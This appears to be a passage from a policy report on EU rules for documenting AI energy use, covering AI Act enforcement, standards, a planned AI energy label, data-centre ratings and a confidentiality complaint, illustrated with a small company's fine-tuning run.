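The Commission could solve this more directly by using its power under Article 53(5) to set measurement methods. The form's instructions on method apply only "in the absence of" such rules. The Commission could publish default values for PUE, server overhead and utilisation, and require providers to use them whenever a supplier withholds the real ones. That would remove nearly every excuse for leaving the energy figure blank, without any need to revise the Code.

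### Who signed, and who publishes figures anyway

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not take on the documentation commitments. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

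Companies that don't join the Code have the same legal duty to document energy use, but must show compliance another way. According to the article, the Commission has indicated it may be tougher on them. They can still use the form as a template, and the Bundesnetzagentur describes it simply as a way for providers to document energy consumption.

Signing the Code has little to do with publishing energy figures. A signatory can meet every commitment in the transparency chapter without publishing any. Google signed, and its public energy figures for Gemini prompts cover only use, not training. Meta refused to sign, but it published the chip-hours and rated chip power that anyone can use to estimate the electricity used to train Llama 3.1 8B. The Olmo 3 developers went further and published measurements.

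The "N/A" option would also not help a company that trains in its own data centres, since no outside operator is withholding information from it. The option matters more for developers that rent their computing. The largest of them spend billions of dollars with cloud companies and could make electricity readings a condition of the contract. A small company renting 64 chips has less bargaining power, but it would still see the type of chip and the hours used on its bill.

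### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce the documentation duty since 2 August 2026. It can start with an informal dialogue, then formally request the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers show a breach, the Commission can require the provider to correct it.

Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine for a model provider at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, and also for ignoring a formal request or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

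These are upper limits, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the Code. A missing energy figure on its own would probably lead to a request for correction before any fine. A provider that deliberately reported a false figure would be in a much weaker position.

In 2026, the Digital Omnibus gave the Commission further powers over AI systems, as distinct from models. These powers cover systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. On 12 October the Commission published draft rules on access to evidence and time limits for fines in such cases. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limitation period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).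 The draft does not apply to fines on model providers for missing documentation, and it adds no duty to report energy use.

The AI Office could use its existing powers to check an "N/A" entry. It could ask the provider for the number of parameters, the training tokens, the hardware days and the cloud bill, then estimate the energy use itself. It can request information from the model's provider but not from the cloud company that withheld the data. But the provider must supply the information it has, and for most models that is enough to make an estimate.

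## Standards, a planned energy label and data-centre rules

As of early December 2026, the EU has no official method for measuring the energy an AI model uses. The European standards bodies have published only a descriptive report, and the Commission has not yet published results from its study of measurement methods. The law on data centres is further along. Operators of larger data centres must already report their electricity use, and the first energy labels for data centres should appear in 2027. But these figures are per building, while the AI Act's are per model, and a small customer such as the Warsaw company may receive neither.

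### What the Commission asked for

Two organisations, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, write European standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. Article 40 of the final Act required the Commission to request documents on energy and resource use as well. In slides from 2024, the Commission listed these documents among the new obligations to take into account in an amended request.

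The amended request does not include them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas, all for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. None concerns energy or general-purpose models. The preamble suggests that this is because the Commission updated the deadline and the technical requirements but kept the list of standards from 2023, which predates the clause on energy. Environmental protection appears only among the general aims that every standard should serve.

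The request addresses resource use only indirectly, by calling for the standards on quality management in particular to cover the technical documentation of high-risk systems, which includes computational resources. The Warsaw company might therefore get a standard way to record the chip-hours used for its CV-ranking tool, but not the kilowatt-hours.

The Bundesnetzagentur, however, states that one request does cover energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, and that the standards bodies have not yet delivered the results. The Commission may have made a separate request, but the regulator may only be describing what the Act requires, since its wording follows Article 40 so closely. In either case, the detailed requirements for documenting energy efficiency do not exist yet.

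Progress has been slow even on the standards the Commission did request. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision. After that date passed, the two bodies adopted "an exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Slides published by the Council of the EU projected the first standards for the second half of 2026.

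The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it soon and could add energy then. The first request took more than three years to produce a single harmonised standard. At that pace, an energy standard requested in early 2027 would arrive in 2030, well after the Commission's review of the subject in August 2028.

### The report on sustainable AI

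The standards bodies have published one document on the subject, CEN-CENELEC's *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is a technical report, which describes issues and good practice but sets no requirements. It covers electricity, water, hardware and land use, and ways to save energy through software, hardware and the choice of location. It is meant to support later standards and voluntary efforts by companies. CEN approved it in February 2025, six months after the AI Act came into force, but it still refers to the Act as an upcoming draft.

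The report's most specific advice is to concentrate on carbon emissions from generating the electricity that AI uses, which developers can calculate from public grid data. Grid operators publish their mix of fuels every half hour, and imports from neighbouring countries can change the result. This level of detail would matter for a short job such as the Warsaw company's full fine-tuning, which takes 50 minutes on four chips and uses 3.9 kWh. If the German grid emitted 0.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh on a windy afternoon and 0.5 on a still evening, the run would cause about 0.8 kilograms of emissions in the afternoon or 2.0 in the evening.

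According to the report, emissions from making the hardware are likely to be negligible compared with those from operating a large language model. The Google study cited earlier broadly supports this, but less strongly when purchases of carbon-free power are counted, because manufacturing then accounts for nearly a third of total emissions.

In November 2025, the French telecoms regulator Arcep (2025) suggested standards that would include a common framework for measuring AI's environmental impact. The framework would have to specify where the measurement stops (at the chip, the server or the building), whether failed runs count, and how to divide the electricity used by shared equipment. Providers currently decide these points themselves when they complete the Model Documentation Form.

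### The Commission's study of measurement methods

The Commission is also paying for a study on energy-efficient and low-emission AI. A consultation for the study opened in April 2026 and ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The Commission invited contributions from model developers and deployers, and from the companies that supply them with components and services. These suppliers include cloud companies, which hold much of the missing data.

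*AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) lists the quantities under discussion. The table shows them for the Warsaw company's full fine-tuning run on rented chips, based on the earlier estimates and an average draw of 600 watts per chip.

| Quantity | The company's run | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and number format | 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, mostly in 16-bit | The company |
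| Power draw | 600 watts per chip | The company, from the chip's sensor |
| Electricity measured by software | 2.0 kWh for the chips | The company |
| Electricity measured by a meter | 3.3 kWh for the servers | The data-centre operator |
| Hardware model and configuration | Four H100s | Both |
| Location of the computation | Germany | The operator |
| Data-centre overheads | PUE of 1.2 | The operator |
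| Energy supply | German grid average | The operator |

This improves considerably on the energy entries in the Model Documentation Form. The overheads would show whether a figure includes cooling, and the location would let a reader convert electricity into emissions. Asking for the number format also makes an estimate from FLOP more reliable, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format.

The consultation distinguishes development, which includes training, from operational use. Jones's account does not mention fine-tuning, but it presumably counts as development. If a provider reported one total for that stage, its instruction fine-tuning would usually be too small to notice in the total, as it would be for Olmo 3.

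Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because most of its electricity can go into generating answers, which takes the same operations as answering a customer. A provider might count this electricity as use and leave it out of the training figure, although the answers served only to train the model. Reporting pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning separately would prevent this. It would also let downstream modifiers compare their electricity use per million training tokens with the original developer's.

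According to Digital Watch, the AI Office has promised a summary of the answers, based on aggregated data and without quotations. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The study is not binding, but the Commission could make the study's method compulsory for model providers through its power to set measurement rules under Article 53(5).

### What an energy label could rate

The Commission is also using the consultation to help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. It would have to find a legal basis for the label and choose what the label measures. Two existing methods take different approaches.

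The AI Energy Score, a project started by Hugging Face, Salesforce and others, runs models on fixed sets of prompts, measures the electricity the chips use, and awards one to five stars for each type of task. This works well for open models, which anyone can run on the same hardware, but the developer has to run the test for closed models.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* instead estimates the energy use of closed models from their observed performance. The group tests open models on known hardware, finds those that perform most like a closed model, and uses their measured power curves to estimate the closed model's energy use. It has carried out more than 2,400 test runs covering over 425 million tokens. Unlike the AI Energy Score, the dashboard also counts the rest of the server, idle capacity, cooling and hardware manufacturing.

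A wider boundary requires more assumptions. By default, CLEER uses a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from gas at 0.64 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh. These settings give about twice the emissions per kWh of server electricity as the German grid average and the PUE of 1.2 used for the Warsaw company. Users can change both settings, but a label would need fixed values.

The choice of workload matters just as much. CLEER gives every model the same number of tokens, so its comparisons mostly measure energy per token. A label built this way would leave out the extra energy that reasoning models use by writing longer answers, as the FLOP entry in the Model Documentation Form does. Measuring energy per completed task would count that extra energy, but the Commission would then have to agree on tasks and keep them up to date.

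Both methods cover only the use of a model. Adding training to a per-query rating would require guessing how many queries the model will answer in its lifetime. Pretraining Llama 3.1 8B took about 1,700 megawatt-hours. That is 1.7 watt-hours per query if the model answers a billion queries, or 55 times what it used per letter in Zschache and Hartwig's tests, but only 0.0017 watt-hours if it answers a trillion. A label would be clearer if it showed training energy as a separate total.

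Fine-tuning would often leave such a rating unchanged. If the Warsaw company merged its LoRA correction into the weights, the finished model would use the same energy per token as the original. The Commission could therefore let fine-tuned versions keep the original model's rating, unless fine-tuning made their answers much longer or shorter. This would spare the makers of Llama's 80,000 or more variants from separate tests in most cases.

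### What data centres already report

The rules for data-centre buildings come from the Energy Efficiency Directive, the EU's general law on saving energy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (European Commission, 2024) requires operators to send information and performance indicators to a European database. It applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (Arthur Cox, 2026). Based on Newkirk and colleagues' measurements, 500 kilowatts is enough to run about 500 H100s with their servers. A university's server room would usually fall below this limit, while the large cloud companies' sites are far above it.

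Many operators have not complied. *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that only 36 per cent of data centres had disclosed their energy use.

The Commission publishes totals from the database. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Europe's data centres used 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about as much as Croatia, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. That much electricity would be enough to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B about 12,000 times. The data are incomplete, so the true total is probably higher. The reported growth of 26 per cent in electricity use and 52 per cent in water use could also partly reflect better reporting. The totals do not separate AI from other uses of data centres, such as video streaming and online shopping.

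### The rating scheme

On 21 September 2026, after a delay caused by a dispute over nuclear power, the Commission proposed a common rating for the same group of data centres. Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and plans to review the scheme by the end of 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The scheme also covers reusing waste heat, generating clean electricity on site, and being able to use less power when the grid is under strain.

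The energy class depends on the data centre's PUE. The thresholds below come from the March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). The Commission revised the draft in July, so the final thresholds may differ. The last column applies each class to the Warsaw company's run, whose servers use 3.3 kWh by the earlier estimate.

| Class | PUE | Electricity for the company's run |
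|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 3.8 kWh |
| B | over 1.15, up to 1.25 | 3.8 to 4.1 kWh |
| C | over 1.25, up to 1.35 | 4.1 to 4.4 kWh |
| D | over 1.35, up to 1.5 | 4.4 to 4.9 kWh |
| E | over 1.5, up to 1.7 | 4.9 to 5.6 kWh |
| F | over 1.7, up to 1.9 | 5.6 to 6.2 kWh |
| G | over 1.9 | over 6.2 kWh |

A class G data centre uses at least 65 per cent more electricity than one at the limit of class A. Moving from a class G site to a class A one could therefore save the company more electricity than switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which cuts the arithmetic by a third.

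PUE does not measure how much useful work the computing equipment does with its electricity. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft for leaving out that equipment's efficiency. A badly written training program that kept its chips waiting for data would not affect the building's class, however much electricity it wasted.

Using less computation can make a data centre's rating worse. Suppose a data centre uses 10 megawatts for computing and 2.4 for cooling and power losses, which gives a PUE of 1.24 and class B. Its customers then adopt more efficient methods, and the power used for computing falls to 7 megawatts. Some of the cooling runs regardless of the load, so the overhead falls only to 2.0 megawatts. Total consumption drops by 27 per cent, but the PUE rises to 1.29 and the rating falls to class C.

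### Minimum standards and a voluntary agreement

A rating informs customers but does not oblige operators to improve. The Commission is considering a stricter measure, minimum performance standards for data centres, and is taking comments until 14 December 2026. It plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study started in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the proposal is due well before the study ends.

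At the same time, the EU wants many more data centres. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) describes a leaked draft plan for a voluntary agreement to speed up construction, with the aim of tripling capacity within five to seven years. The agreement would not impose new environmental commitments. It is only a draft, and the Commission could still pursue binding minimum standards separately.

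More efficient buildings alone cannot offset growth on that scale. If every data centre cut its PUE from 1.5 to 1.2, total electricity use per unit of computing equipment would fall by 20 per cent. Three times as much equipment, used just as heavily, would still consume 2.4 times as much electricity as today.

### The complaint about secret figures

In late September 2026, Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, filed a complaint against the Commission under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The complaint challenges a 2024 law that bars the Commission and national governments from publishing data on individual sites. Technology companies had campaigned for this confidentiality. Stanciuc also reports the objection that the new label will show ratios instead of actual consumption. A small data centre and one a hundred times its size can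 have the same PUE and the same class, although their effects on the local grid are very different.

Companies say they keep electricity figures secret to protect their commercial interests. This argument has some force when one company occupies a whole site, because a rival could use the figure to estimate how much computing the company has. It is weaker when many customers share a site, because a rival could learn little about any one of them from the total. People who live near a planned data centre, or who pay for new power lines, also have an interest in knowing how much electricity it will use.

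The treaty's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint is admissible. No decision seems to have become public by early December. If the committee admits the complaint, it would still have to examine its merits.

### From a building's electricity to one training run

Publishing every site's consumption would help neighbours and grid planners, but it would not tell the Warsaw company how much energy its own run used. Even the smallest data centre covered by the rules would use more than 5,000 megawatt-hours in a year at full load with a PUE of 1.2, and the company's 3.9 kWh is less than a millionth of that.

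The AI Act does not fill the gap. Meta's documentation would cover only Meta's own training, and the company fine-tuning the model has no right to see the energy entry. That company's own run is far too small to make it a model provider, so nobody has to document the electricity the run uses. The AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them, while the EU's database and labels cover only data centres in the EU. A company that rented chips in the United States would therefore not get even an energy class for the data centre.

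Shared equipment makes the calculation harder. Orange's *AI's environmental footprint* names the extensive sharing of resources as a complication in measuring the impact of any individual AI system. To give a customer a usable figure, a supplier would have to pass on four things:

- the electricity that the servers used during the rental, preferably from a meter
- the customer's share of it, and the rule for calculating that share
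- the data centre's PUE, with the period it covers
- the location and the source of the electricity.

The first three are enough for the energy figure:

electricity for the job = customer's share of server electricity × PUE

The rule for dividing the electricity can matter more than the building's class. The Warsaw company rents four of the eight H100s in a server for 50 minutes, and those four chips use 2.0 kWh. Suppose everything in the server except the eight chips draws a constant 3 kilowatts. If the supplier divides that equally among the chips, the company's share of the server's electricity is about 3.3 kWh, or 3.9 kWh with a PUE of 1.2. If nobody rents the other four chips, the supplier might assign the whole server's electricity to the company, including 100 watts for each idle chip. The company's total would then be 4.8 kWh, or 5.8 kWh with the same PUE. Both calculations are defensible,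 so suppliers would need a common rule.

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service need a different figure, because they pay by the token and may never learn which chips the supplier used. The supplier could multiply the monthly electricity use of its fine-tuning servers by the PUE, then divide by the number of tokens it trained on that month. At the Warsaw company's rate, the result would be about 0.04 kWh per million tokens. Ideally the supplier would publish a separate average for each model and method, since a token takes far more computation in a 70-billion-parameter model than in an 8-billion-parameter one.

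Suppliers may object that such figures would reveal how much of their equipment stands idle. They could avoid this by reporting one total that includes idle capacity without showing it separately. As Stanciuc describes it, the confidentiality rule should not prevent this, because it binds the Commission and national governments, not operators.

The AI Act does not require cloud companies to pass these figures on. The Commission can set measurement methods for model providers, but those providers usually get their computing from another company. This gap is behind the "N/A" entry in the Model Documentation Form. Requiring suppliers to share the figures would remove large developers' excuse for omitting them, and would also help companies too small to be providers. The Commission could include this requirement in the data-centre law it plans to propose in 2027.

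The Warsaw company's bill is only $10, so it cannot negotiate special terms and will have to rely on standard ones. The labels should give it one of the missing numbers, the PUE. Even if a label showed only class B, the company could assume a PUE of 1.2 and be wrong by at most about 4 per cent. It would still have to estimate how much energy the server used.
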